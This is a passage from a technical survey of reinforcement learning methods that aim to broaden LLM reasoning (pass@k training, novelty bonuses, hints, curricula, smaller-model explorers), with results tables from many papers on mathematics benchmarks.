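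The argument is stronger when the model can't tell problems apart. Suppose answer A is correct on 60% of a group of similar-looking problems and answer B on the other 40%. Always answering A gives a pass@1 of 60%, while answering A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time gives 52%. Pass@1 training therefore pushes the model towards always answering A, and coverage then stays at 60% however many attempts it gets. The 60:40 mixture gets the highest Brier score and solves nearly every problem within 16 attempts.

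Fan's remedy is proper scoring policy optimization. The gradient of the Brier score shows what training on a proper score would change. It is the same as the gradient of an ordinary reward of

2 × (1 − q(a)) for the correct answer, and −2 × q(a) for a wrong one.

If 2 of 8 rollouts are correct, 4 give one wrong answer and 2 give another, training on the Brier score gives each correct rollout a reward of +1.5, each rollout with the more common wrong answer −1.0, and each with the other wrong answer −0.5. GRPO would give all six wrong rollouts the same penalty. With only two possible answers, the Brier score equals 2 × pass@2 − 1, so training for either gives the same result. With more answers, the Brier score, unlike pass@k, also discourages the model from concentrating on one wrong answer.

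### Is pass@k a good target?

Yu argued in 2025 that pass@k is a useful diagnostic but a poor training objective, partly because the learning signal disappears on both very easy and very hard problems. The gradient of pass@k is k(1 − p)^(k−1)∇p, where p is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. On easy problems, the factor k(1 − p)^(k−1) approaches zero. On very hard ones, it approaches k, but ∇p shrinks along with p. At p = 0.001, 98% of groups of 16 contain no correct rollout, and PKPO, Pass@k Training and MaxRL give such groups no update.

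The loss of signal on easy problems is deliberate, since further training on them can hurt performance on other problems. The main drawback is on problems of medium difficulty, where a model that succeeds half the time still has a lot to gain at one attempt. MaxRL keeps its weight on these problems. On hard problems, pass@k training does better than pass@1 training because it gives each rare success up to k times as much weight. The ARC-AGI-1 results suggest that this extra weight can restart a stalled run. It only helps if the model occasionally succeeds.

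Training for pass@k can also lower pass@1, which is a more practical problem because users usually see one response. In the example with words and code, the mixture that maximises pass@16 uses code 81% of the time. This raises pass@16 from 99.3% to almost 100% but lowers pass@1 from 62.7% to 47.0%, well below its level before training. Maximising pass@4 instead would leave pass@1 at 57%. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) studies a similar model, in which problems share a fixed set of strategies, and argues that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) cites the decline in pass@1 under pass@k training and keeps pass@1 as its objective, while trying to preserve the gradients from rare correct rollouts.

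In real runs, training for pass@k has lowered pass@1 by less than in the example, and by at most 4 points in Walder and Karkhanis's tests. They also trained one model for pass@8 during the first 1,500 steps and for pass@1 afterwards. That model ended with the same pass@1 as a model trained for pass@1 throughout, and with higher pass@k at every larger k they tested. Two-stage runs by Chen, Qin and colleagues also suggest that the loss is partly avoidable. A model choosing among a fixed set of strategies has to trade pass@1 against pass@k, but a model that is still learning can improve both.

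The most basic objection to pass@k training is that it doesn't directly encourage a model to try anything new, because its gradient on each problem only rescales the pass@1 gradient. Any variety it produces comes from how it weights problems relative to one another. That weighting matters, as the code example shows, and pass@k is the right quantity to improve when a developer can run many attempts through a reliable checker. But if the checker looks only at final answers, training for pass@k also rewards lucky guesses.

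## Rewarding answers and reasoning the model has not tried

Pass@k training still doesn't distinguish among the wrong responses in a group, or among the correct ones. An exploration bonus adds reward for responses that are new or rare by some measure. Two wrong responses can then receive different advantages, so a group in which every response is wrong can still change the model.

The classical version counts how often each option has been tried. For example, a gambler might be choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. An upper confidence bound (UCB) rule adds a bonus proportional to 1/√N to each machine's average payout, where N is the number of times the gambler has tried it. The error in an average of N payouts shrinks at about the same rate, so the bonus allows for the chance that a machine with few tries is better than its average so far. A machine tried 4 times might get a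 bonus of 0.5, and one tried 100 times a bonus of 0.1.

Counting whole responses doesn't work because two long texts are almost never identical. N is 1 for nearly every response, so nearly all of them get the same bonus, which disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. Novelty therefore needs a coarser measure that can treat different texts as the same. Researchers have tried comparing responses by their final answers, the model's internal representations, their wording and formulas, and the methods they use. Matrenok and colleagues point out that researchers tested these measures in different settings and that no standard choice has emerged.

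### Counting final answers

In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) count how often each final answer appears. Their base models gave fewer than 50 different answers per training problem on average, even over many samples, so answers repeat often enough to make counting practical.

They first used these counts to study ordinary GRPO. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, they compared all the responses sampled during a training run with the same number from the base model. The model in training solved new problems faster at first but had solved fewer by the end. It had also produced fewer different answers than the base model on the problems it hadn't solved. GRPO gives every rollout on an unsolved problem an advantage of zero, so if problems didn't affect each other, the model would have kept answering these problems as the base model does. The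 loss of variety must have spread from the problems it was solving, which is another case of interference between problems. The comparison is not exact, because the two models left somewhat different problems unsolved.

The bonus for an answer a is

b(a) = min(1, 1/√N(a)),

where N(a) is the number of times that answer has appeared for the problem so far in training. Song and colleagues multiply it by a coefficient of 0.1 or 0.2 and add it to the GRPO advantage. The update skips the tokens of the final answer itself, so that the model can't earn the bonus by writing an unusual number after its usual reasoning.

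This plain version solved more training problems than GRPO but didn't consistently improve test results. The slot-machine argument fits poorly here, because a checker's verdict on an answer never changes. One attempt is enough to show that an answer is wrong, yet the bonus keeps rewarding it until it becomes common. Song and colleagues suspect that these repeat visits to wrong answers hurt performance on new problems. They therefore tried three variants that can also penalise an answer:

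- **UCB-Mean** subtracts the average bonus of the other rollouts in the group.
- **UCB-Con** subtracts a constant. With a constant of 0.5, answers seen fewer than four times gain and answers seen more than four times lose.
- **Batch** ignores history and subtracts the share of the group made up of other rollouts with the same answer.

The table shows these rules applied, with a coefficient of 0.2, to a group of eight rollouts. Two give the correct answer, which has appeared 4 times so far. Four give a common wrong answer (seen 64 times), one gives a less common wrong answer (seen 16 times), and one gives a wrong answer that has never appeared before.

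| Rule | Correct | Common wrong | Less common wrong | New wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Plain UCB | +1.83 | −0.55 | −0.53 | −0.38 |
| UCB-Mean | +1.77 | −0.63 | −0.60 | −0.43 |
| UCB-Con | +1.73 | −0.65 | −0.63 | −0.48 |
| Batch | +1.71 | −0.65 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The new wrong answer still has a negative advantage under every rule, so in a mixed group the bonus only reduces the penalty. The bonus has a larger effect when all the rollouts are wrong. If the checker had marked the first answer wrong too, GRPO's advantages would all be zero and the bonus alone would determine the update. UCB-Con would then give +0.10 to the new answer and −0.08 to the common one.

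Batch closely resembles the Brier-score reward that Fan proposed, but it gives repetition much less weight.

Song and colleagues trained both models on MATH and on a sample of 3,840 DAPO problems. The next table gives pass@1 followed by pass@32 after 700 steps, in per cent, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Llama, MATH | Llama, DAPO | Qwen, MATH | Qwen, DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
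| GRPO | 21.5 / 39.5 | 19.6 / 36.2 | 38.1 / 59.3 | 39.9 / 58.0 |
| Plain UCB | 23.3 / 42.5 | 20.8 / 38.8 | 37.2 / 58.2 | 39.2 / 58.0 |
| UCB-Con | 22.8 / 41.7 | 24.2 / 39.3 | 39.1 / 57.8 | 41.9 / 58.9 |
| Batch | 23.8 / 42.6 | 22.7 / 41.0 | 38.2 / 61.0 | 41.2 / 59.4 |

Batch beats GRPO in every column, by 1.4 to 4.8 points at 32 attempts, but these scores come from the end of long runs, after every method had declined from an earlier peak. At each method's best checkpoint, Batch and GRPO were within half a point of each other at pass@32 in all four settings. Batch therefore seems mainly to slow the later decline, which stopping earlier would also avoid. The results also stop at 32 attempts and leave out the base models, so they don't show whether the trained models' curves still cross those of the base models.

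Counting answers also assumes that learning from one response carries over to others with the same answer. Song and colleagues analyze a simplified model with K possible responses and a much smaller number m of possible answers. They prove that without any carry-over, every algorithm has losses that grow with K in the worst case. The losses depend on m instead if carry-over is complete.

### Exploring in training and varying answers at test time

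The historical bonuses and Batch reward different kinds of variety. A historical bonus rewards answers that are rare over the whole run, so a model could maximise it by giving the same rare answer eight times in one step. The model would then explore new answers from one step to the next but show no variety within a step. Under Batch, which rewards variety within a step, a model could repeat the same eight different answers at every step and never try a new one.

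The measurements follow the same pattern, although neither extreme occurred in practice. UCB-Con solved more training problems than Batch. On unsolved problems, a group of eight rollouts contained an average of 4.8 different answers with GRPO, 4.9 with UCB-Con and 5.4 with Batch. Historical exploration with UCB-Con thus barely changed how varied the model's answers were at a given moment, which is what pass@k measures.

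As with Pass@k Training, some of the extra variety may come from more varied guessing rather than better reasoning, and none of these experiments distinguishes the two. On 996 problems that Llama had failed to solve in 512 attempts, UCB-Con and Batch solved more during training than GRPO, but training on those problems did not meaningfully improve results on the test benchmarks.

Counting answers helps little when correct responses differ only in their reasoning. A proof has no short final answer to count, and two programs that pass the same tests can work in different ways.

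### Novelty in the model's own representations

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measure novelty with the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each token before predicting the next one. Averaging the last layer's hidden states over a response gives one vector h for the whole response. Two responses that the model represents similarly have similar vectors, even if their wording differs. The bonus, called RepExp, is

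b = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ.

The sum runs over all the rollouts in the group, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant. The bonus is large if h points in a direction that few other responses share. It extends counting to responses that are similar but not identical. If every response vector had length 1 and pointed along one of several perpendicular directions, the bonus would be 1/(λ + N), where N is the number of responses in the same direction as h. With λ = 1, seven responses that share a direction would each get 0.125, and a single response in another direction would get 0.5. Before computing the bonus, the actual method subtracts the group's average vector and compresses the vectors to 32 or 128 dimensions.

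Tuyls and colleagues multiply the bonus by 0.01 and add it to the reward before GRPO computes advantages. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, so the bonus's effect depends heavily on how much the group's rewards vary. With 2 correct rollouts out of 8, the bonus changes an advantage by about 0.02 at most. When all eight are correct, the rewards differ only in their bonuses, and the division scales these differences up to the size of ordinary advantages. In the example, the unusual response would get +2.65 and the other seven −0.38, however small the coefficient. The method therefore acts mostly on problems that the model already solves every time, where plain GRPO gives every rollout an advantage of zero.

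A group with only wrong answers would stretch the bonus in the same way and strongly reinforce the most unusual mistake. Tuyls and colleagues found that giving such groups a bonus hurt performance, so they don't give one.

Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and drew 256 test responses per problem. On MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2024, GRPO fell below the base model at large k, while RepExp matched or exceeded the base model, with a small loss at low k. RepExp reached GRPO's pass@256 with between a third and a thirteenth as many attempts across the three benchmarks, including 80 attempts on AIME 2024. It also did better at large k than the unlikeliness reward, which favours improbable correct responses, although it was slightly behind that method on AIME up to 64 attempts. Tuyls and colleagues left out the original unlikeliness method's extra gradient pass and stronger KL penalty.

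These results are among the clearest for a bonus at large k, because they include the base model. But they cover only one 7B model, and AIME 2024 was used both to choose the checkpoint and to test it. Training steps took 37% longer because the base model had to process every response to produce the hidden states.

Tuyls and colleagues also measured how probable responses to MATH problems were under the base model. GRPO's responses were more probable than the base model's own, while RepExp's were less probable, which they interpret as a sign that RepExp does more than sharpen the base model. The pass@k curves are better evidence, because RepExp's bonus rewards responses that are unusual for the base model, and a model that had only learned to write in an unusual way would also produce less probable responses.

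The measure's usefulness depends on the quality of the representations behind it. In a separate test without training, Tuyls and colleagues sampled thousands of responses per problem and used the bonus to choose which ones to check first. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, this more than halved the number of checks needed to find a correct response on four of five tasks. With the weakest models, such as Qwen2.5-0.5B, it either didn't help or made the results worse. It also didn't help when they sampled at a temperature of 1.5, probably because incoherent text looks novel.

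### Differences in wording and formulas

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, compare the texts directly. Their method, DIVER, has two measures of how much a response differs from the rest of its group:

- **Textual diversity** is the average of 1 − BLEU over the other responses, where BLEU scores the overlap in short sequences of words.
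- **Equational diversity** is the share of the response's formulas that appear in none of the other responses. If a response contains ten formulas and four are unique to it, its score is 0.4.

DIVER caps the score, multiplies it by a coefficient that shrinks during training and adds it to the reward of correct responses only.

This bonus changes which responses earn the most reward, although Hu and colleagues present a proof that it leaves the best possible policy unchanged. The proof treats the bonus as a series of per-token rewards, each equal to the change in diversity at that step. Such rewards leave the best policy unchanged if they cancel out over a complete response, but these add up to the diversity of the finished text. Because only correct responses receive the bonus, a model that maximises the reward still answers correctly, but it now gives correct responses that differ from one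 another, which is the purpose of the method.

The table gives average pass@1 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent, on six mathematics benchmarks and three benchmarks of science and general knowledge.

| Method | Mathematics | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with clip-higher | 40.7 | 55.2 |
| Covariance-based entropy control | 41.8 | 56.0 |
| Pass@k Training | 41.5 | 55.3 |
| DIVER, textual | 42.3 | 58.4 |
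| DIVER, equational | 43.0 | 56.5 |
| DIVER, both measures | 43.1 | 58.8 |

Unlike most methods that improve pass@k, DIVER also raised pass@1. It beat GRPO with clip-higher by 1.5 to 1.7 points in mathematics on four other models with up to 8 billion parameters.

At 32 attempts, DIVER solved 50.0% of AIME 2025, against 43.3% for entropy control, and 68.9% of OlympiadBench, against 66.8% for GRPO. At 1,024 attempts on AIME 2024, it reached 86.7%, 6.7 points ahead of the next method. Each AIME lead is two problems out of 30. All the trained models stayed well ahead of the base model up to 1,024 attempts, unlike in most of the studies in earlier sections. Differences in prompts or answer formats might explain this, so these results are weak evidence that DIVER in particular prevents the curves from crossing.

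Hu and colleagues also tested making wrong responses eligible for the bonus. Responses grew much longer and test accuracy fell sharply, because rambling is an easy way to differ from other texts. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy remained poor. Song and colleagues rewarded rare wrong answers without such a collapse, perhaps because a longer response still has only one final answer.

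Restricting the bonus to correct responses doesn't stop a model from earning it by paraphrasing. A response that solves an equation in the usual way but in different words has high textual diversity. Equational diversity is harder to inflate by rewording, although different notation or an unnecessary intermediate step could still add unique formulas.

### Asking for a different method

Duan and Thomson see paraphrase as the main weakness of earlier diversity methods. They report that the varied responses from two of them, Upskill and DRA-GRPO, often differ in style without differing in method. Duan and Thomson (2026), in *ROAM-GRPO*, instead prompt the model for another solution and train it on the result. The procedure starts whenever all eight rollouts for a problem are correct:

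1. Take the correct rollout of median length and put its first 300 characters in a prompt as "Method 1".
2. Ask the model to continue with "Method 2 (a genuinely different approach)", and sample several responses.
3. Discard responses with a wrong final answer. A 9-billion-parameter judge model then removes those with unsound reasoning and scores the rest from 0 (certainly a different method) to 100 (certainly the same one).
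4. Choose the lowest-scoring response, provided that it scores below 95.
5. Train the model to reproduce this response and the shortest of the original correct ones, given only the problem.

The last step teaches the model to use, without being asked, a method it previously used only on request. Keeping one of the original solutions is meant to stop the new one from replacing it. The cut-off of 95 is lenient, since a score of 50 already indicates uncertainty. When all alternatives are close to the original, the procedure can still train on a solution the judge rates as probably the same.

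Duan and Thomson trained Qwen3.5-2B on 1,000 of the hardest MATH problems. They tested it on 400 other problems from the same level and 400 from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems. They also tried a delayed version that starts the procedure only after 5,000 steps of GRPO. The pass@16 columns show scores at each method's best checkpoint, and the pass@1 columns show scores at step 6,000, all in per cent.

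| Method | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, best pass@16 | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, best pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 69.7 | 91.0 | 20.5 | 41.3 |
| ROAM-GRPO | 55.5 | 89.8 | 14.4 | 43.2 |
| Delayed ROAM-GRPO | – | – | – | 46.0 |

ROAM-GRPO lost 14 points of pass@1 on MATH without improving pass@16. The delayed version did better on Omni-MATH, where it solved 38 problems that GRPO missed and missed 19 that GRPO solved. But these counts come from the checkpoint of each method that scored best on the test set itself, and the delayed version's pass@16 fluctuated after that checkpoint.

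To check that the solution methods differed, Duan and Thomson had Claude Opus 5.5 sort the final models' responses by method. On MATH problems that both models could solve, ROAM-GRPO used 0.25 more methods per problem than GRPO when only correct responses were counted, and 0.84 more when all responses were counted. On Omni-MATH, the corresponding differences for the delayed version were 0.10 and 0.65. Much of the added variety therefore comes from failed attempts, which is consistent with the drop in pass@1.

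ROAM-GRPO also depends on a judge during training, and an audit described earlier found that judge models often miss errors in reasoning. Duan and Thomson chose a 2B model because larger ones seemed to have memorised several solutions to the available problems. The method might therefore improve a larger model less.

### Letting a smaller model explore

Shen and colleagues divide changes to GRPO into those that alter the reward and those that alter which responses enter the update. Exploration bonuses alter the reward. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the responses by having a smaller model from the same family supply some of the rollouts.

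Before GRPO training, Qwen3-4B-Base's pass@k on AIME overtook the 8B model's at about 32 attempts and the 14B model's at about 200. Among 64 responses to a problem, the share of different final answers was 57.6% for the 1.7B model and 47.6% for the 14B model. Some of this extra variety comes from the smaller model being wrong more often.

Xu and colleagues argue that a smaller model is a better source of variety than a higher temperature. Temperature adds randomness independently at every token, and the deviations accumulate, as they do with an entropy bonus. A smaller model also makes different choices, but does so consistently throughout a response. In their experiments, training at a temperature of 1.5 became unstable and ended with lower accuracy.

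The method, S2L-PO, keeps the smaller model frozen. That model supplies all the rollouts at first, then its share falls linearly to zero by the halfway point of training. The rest of the run is ordinary GRPO.

Learning from another model's responses requires a correction. The ratio r in GRPO's objective normally compares the updated model with its own slightly older version. Here it is the large model's probability for a response divided by the small model's. A response that the small model produces ten times as often as the large one gets a tenth of the weight, so on average the update stays close to what the large model's own samples would give. With the small model's responses included, fewer groups miss a rare solution entirely. But the correction becomes unreliable when the models differ too much. If each of 1,000 tokens were 1% less likely under the large model, the ratio for the whole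 response would be about 0.00004, and the response would barely affect the update.

The gradual handover limits this problem. When the small model supplied all the rollouts throughout training, accuracy rose quickly, levelled off and then fell as the large model diverged from it. Switching to the large model's own rollouts abruptly, or over a shorter transition, also did worse than the gradual handover. The table gives pass@1 in per cent.

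| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 15.0 | 12.1 | 57.3 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, 1.7B explorer | 23.8 | 22.5 | 61.5 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, GRPO | 18.0 | 12.9 | 58.7 | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, 4B explorer | 24.4 | 14.6 | 62.7 | 21.9 |

Xu and colleagues then filtered the 1.7B model's rollouts until they were no more varied than the 8B model's. The AIME scores fell to 14.7% and 12.0%, the same as with plain GRPO, which supports their view that variety produces the gain. Sampling from the smaller model also takes less compute, and several training runs can reuse its responses.

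The GRPO scores are low for models of this size. In the experiments by Yue and colleagues, the older Qwen2.5-7B reached 74.4% on MATH500 after 150 steps. S2L-PO's lead may therefore partly reflect faster early learning, and a longer GRPO run could catch up. Xu and colleagues also report only pass@1 for the trained models, so the results don't show whether the large model acquires any of the small model's advantage at large k, which is the method's starting point.

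## Problems the model never solves in training

Drawing some rollouts from a smaller model makes a group more varied, but if every rollout is still wrong, GRPO gives each one an advantage of zero. A model with success probability p on a problem needs about 0.69/p attempts for an even chance of at least one correct response. At p = 0.0001, that is roughly 6,900 attempts, or about 870 groups of eight, but a training run may visit a problem only 20 times.

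| p | Attempts for an even chance of success | Chance of a correct rollout, G = 8 | G = 64 | G = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | 7.7% | 47% | 99% |
| 0.001 | 693 | 0.8% | 6.2% | 40% |
| 0.0001 | 6,931 | 0.08% | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| 0.00001 | 69,315 | 0.008% | 0.06% | 0.5% |

Problems this hard can make up a large part of a training set. *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration* reports that Qwen3-4B, given 32 attempts at each problem, found a correct answer to fewer than half of the about 17,000 problems in DAPO's set.

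Even when a problem has had no correct rollouts, training on other problems may teach the model something that raises p, the probability of a correct rollout on that problem.

### The Matthew effect

*Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs* (Noukhovitch, 2026) examines which problems a model gets better at during Olmo 3.1 RL-Zero, a mathematics training run that starts from the open base model Olmo 3 7B. Noukhovitch tested the model on the 30 AIME 2025 problems and labelled a problem "hard" if the base model failed it in all 32 attempts. He divided the rest evenly into "medium" problems, with an average success rate of 3.8%, and "easy" problems, with an average of 22.7%.

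The average score rose during training, mostly because the model went from sometimes solving the easy problems to usually solving them. At the end of training, it still failed all 32 attempts on most of the hard problems. Noukhovitch calls this the Matthew effect, after the biblical line that those who have will be given more.

A score of zero out of 32 is a loose definition of hard, since p could still be as high as 9%. But a problem with p = 0.02 would score zero only about half the time, so if most hard problems had been that easy, about half would have scored above zero at the next measurement even without training. For most of them, p was therefore probably well below 2% both before and after training. The AIME problems weren't in the training set, so all-wrong groups can't directly explain the result, but what the model learned from other problems did little to help it solve these.

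*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) found equally little carry-over between training problems. Extra training on 60 of 353 hard problems that the model could occasionally solve raised the success rate on those 60 from 10% to 28%. The other 293 problems and a held-out set did not improve. The result doesn't rule out benefits for problems of medium difficulty.

To counter the Matthew effect, Noukhovitch proposes Never Give Up, a training method that targets the hard problems, and applies it to mathematics and programming. Other methods temporarily make a problem easier to help the model reach a first success.

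### Hints and partial solutions

In *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) present NuRL, a method that gives the model hints it has written itself. Before training, the model receives a problem and its correct answer and explains why the answer is right. It then condenses the explanation into a short hint that names the key idea without giving away the steps or the answer.

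Training proceeds as in GRPO unless all G rollouts for a problem are wrong. In that case, the software samples a new group, adding a hint to the prompt for G − 1 of the rollouts. Leaving the hint out for one rollout makes it less likely that the whole group is correct, which would again make every advantage zero. At test time the model gets no hints.

The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on six benchmarks of mathematics, science and general reasoning.

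| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | OctoThinker-3B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.9 | 42.6 | 79.3 |
| NuRL, the model's own hints | 37.5 | 44.4 | 80.1 |
| NuRL, hints from OpenAI's o4-mini | 39.3 | 45.7 | 80.7 |

These gains of one to three points are modest, but Chen, Peng and colleagues also report that NuRL raised pass@1024, while GRPO left it at the base model's level. Hints worked best when training introduced them only after ordinary GRPO had stopped improving.

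When the model writes its own hints, NuRL is between training without help and training with outside help. The checker already has the correct answer, but GRPO uses it only to mark responses right or wrong. A hint based on the answer can give the model much more information. When o4-mini writes the hints, they also carry knowledge from a stronger model.

Hints that revealed more of the answer worked less well, and revealing the whole answer made results worse. Wen and colleagues' analysis of GRPO suggests why. Rewards favour sound reasoning only to the extent that it reaches the correct answer more often than unsound reasoning does. A model that can see the answer can copy it after any reasoning, so sound reasoning has almost no advantage.

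*POPE* (2026) gives the model the opening of a solution written by a person or another model, instead of a hint. For each hard problem, it looks for the shortest opening that lets the model succeed at least occasionally. The training set then contains both the original problem and a version with the opening attached, where the model has to finish the solution.

For this to work, practice with the opening must also help when the model sees only the problem. The model often restates the supplied steps in its own reasoning before continuing. If it later reaches similar steps unaided, what it learned about continuing from them should still apply. In probabilities, if h is the key idea,

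p ≥ P(model finds h) × P(correct, given h).

Suppose a model finds the key idea once in 1,000 attempts and can finish the solution from there 2% of the time. Its probability p of solving the problem this way is 0.00002, and its pass@1024 is 2%. If practice raises the chance of finishing to 60%, p becomes 0.0006 and pass@1024 rises to 46%, even though the model finds the idea no more often. Pass@1 would still be nearly zero, so the improvement can show up mainly at large k. Practice at finishing would not have this effect if the model never found the idea.

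The earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, reports that a model trained with the method solved more hard training problems without the opening than one trained with standard reinforcement learning, and that the method improved both pass@1 and pass@k. If the opening gave so much help that the problem became easy, the benefit didn't carry over to the problem without it.

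### Remedies that failed on hard problems

*POPE* also tested several simpler remedies on problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts, with up to 32,000 tokens per response. An entropy bonus and a looser upper clipping limit both raised token entropy sharply, but neither led the model to solve more of the problems.

The clipping result follows from GRPO's formula, since loosening the clipping limit changes nothing in a group where every advantage is zero. An entropy bonus still affects such groups, but only by adding randomness, which also introduces mistakes into long calculations.

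Training on easy problems as well as hard ones made the share of hard problems that the model could solve rise faster at first, but that share levelled off lower than when the model trained on hard problems alone. *POPE* attributes this to "ray interference", in which problems that already earn rewards dominate the updates. In an ordinary run, the share of problems without a correct response in 16 rollouts fell and then rose. After about 150 steps, the unsolved problems included some that the base model could solve.

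Prakash and Buvanesh, by contrast, recommend adding every easier version of the task that a developer can find. They studied a task in which the model has to find a path through a graph and initially earns no reward. The two results are compatible if the kind of easy problem matters. Learning to search a small graph is direct practice for searching a large one because both require the same procedure. An easy algebra problem may have little in common with a hard number theory problem, even though training on either updates the same parameters.

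### Curricula with a few teacher solutions

A curriculum tries to choose problems that are just within reach and to move on as the model improves. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combine this with a small amount of help from a teacher model. They repeat the following steps three times:

1. Sample up to 256 responses per problem and record when the first correct one appears, averaged over three rounds of sampling. Problems first solved between attempts 33 and 256 count as "frontier", and problems with no success in 256 attempts as "beyond".
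2. Choose ten frontier problems close to the 32-attempt cut-off and ten beyond problems close to the limit of 256. Fine-tune the model on solutions to these problems that the teacher has written.
3. Run ordinary GRPO on a range of difficulties that contains enough solvable problems to provide a signal, while including as many of the hardest ones as possible.

The method was used to train five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on part of DAPO's problem set. On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, it raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Pass@1 also improved on every model.

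A gain of nearly ten points at 256 attempts is large compared with the gains from most of the remedies in earlier sections. It probably comes mainly from AIME, because models of this size already solve almost all of MATH500 within 256 attempts. If so, the five models solve, on average, about four more of the 30 problems on each AIME test. The method differs from ordinary RLVR in its choice of problems and its use of a teacher, and the overall gain doesn't show how much each contributes.

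The teacher covers only about 60 problems, but it could still matter a great deal because Cai and colleagues asked it to try several approaches and check its work in its solutions, habits that could help on any problem. Learning the solution to a particular problem seems less likely to help with others. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, training on a teacher's derivation raised the success rate on the treated problems from 12% to 59% but had no effect on neighbouring problems.

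### Learning from wrong responses alone

*What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces NAPO, which gets a training signal from groups in which every rollout is wrong, without hints, solutions or a teacher. NAPO runs GRPO unchanged when a group contains a correct rollout, and otherwise gives the rollouts penalties of different sizes.

NAPO sets the size of the penalty by how much of a response's uncertainty comes early. The exponential of a token's entropy is roughly the number of options the model is choosing between. NAPO averages this number over the first fifth of the response and divides it by the average over the whole response. A response with 1.5 options per token at the start and 1.2 overall scores 1.25. Higher scores bring larger penalties, because a penalty changes the model more where the model was undecided.

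Zhu and colleagues chose this measure after training Qwen2.5-Math-7B for ten steps on a fixed set of 1,024 problems. Wrong responses showed more early uncertainty on problems that the model was about to solve than on problems that stayed unsolved. They also ran training twice from the same checkpoint, changing only the random sampling. They considered the run with more early uncertainty better because it solved slightly more new training problems (120 against about 118). But it also stopped solving more problems that it had solved before (116 against about 103), so its net gain was only 4 problems, compared with 15 for the other run. Early uncertainty may predict which problems are about to switch between solved and unsolved without predicting whether coverage will grow.

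NAPO raised pass@256 by 10.0 points on AIME 2024 and 6.6 points on AIME 2025, which amounts to three more problems solved on the first and two more on the second. On the validation sets, it solved more problems than the comparison runs within the first 50 steps but ended at a similar level, so there it mainly sped up training. The AIME gains agree with the earlier finding that training only on problems with no successes, with a penalty for wrong answers, raised pass@256 on difficult benchmarks.

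### Longer and wider training

Sampling more answers is the most direct way to find a first success, and it adds no outside information. ProRL, NVIDIA's recipe for prolonged training, runs for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. It keeps a KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with a copy of the current one, so the penalty discourages sudden changes without permanently tying the model to its starting point. ProRL also uses DAPO's higher clipping limit and, like DAPO, discards groups whose answers all receive the same reward.

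Longer training by itself extends the search slowly. If the model visits each problem ten times as often, it gains an even chance of solving at least once only those problems that are ten times less likely to be solved on any one attempt. Any larger benefit has to come from skills that the model learns on one problem and uses on another.

BroRL, a follow-up to ProRL, increases the number of rollouts per problem to 512. It continued training a ProRL model that had stopped improving after about 3,000 steps, and the model began to improve again. One group of 512 contains as many responses as 64 groups of eight, so wider groups don't reduce the number of responses needed for a first success. But they make common and rare correct solutions more likely to appear in the same update. This is the basis of BroRL's theoretical argument, in which sampled responses always help raise p, while the effect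 on unsampled correct responses can be negative but shrinks as the group grows. A large group also raises the limit on GRPO's average weight for hard problems, from 2.65 with eight rollouts to 22.6 with 512.

*ProRL* reports that its model outperforms the base model across a wide range of k, including on tasks where the base model never succeeds. In Wu and colleagues' counts, however, the model lost several times as many problems as it gained, which gives less reason to expect better coverage in general. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) provides a more direct test with 181 high-school-level mathematics problems. Each went unsolved in 1,024 attempts by at least one open model with up to 8 billion parameters, and 41 went unsolved by all of the models.

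*MATH-Beyond* excludes problems that the base models could already solve. ProRL's 1.5B model and DeepScaleR-1.5B both performed poorly on it with 1,024 attempts, which challenges the view that longer training makes new problems solvable. The test problems come from the DAPO and DeepScaleR training sets, so DeepScaleR-1.5B had probably trained on some of them, but training on a problem does little if no rollout ever solves it.

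### New skills in controlled tasks

Mathematics benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting new skills, because nobody knows exactly what a base model learned from its training text. So researchers have built tasks that the model is unlikely to have seen.

Sun and colleagues (2025) used Manufactoria, an old computer game about testing robots that read coloured tapes. According to Berkeley RDI, a research centre at the University of California, they turned the game into a small programming language with only two kinds of instruction, one that reads and moves along the tape and one that writes on it. A solution has to combine these into procedures such as sorting symbols or checking whether their number is even, without ordinary loops or variables. Some of the problems are so hard that even GPT-5 would have a success rate of zero.

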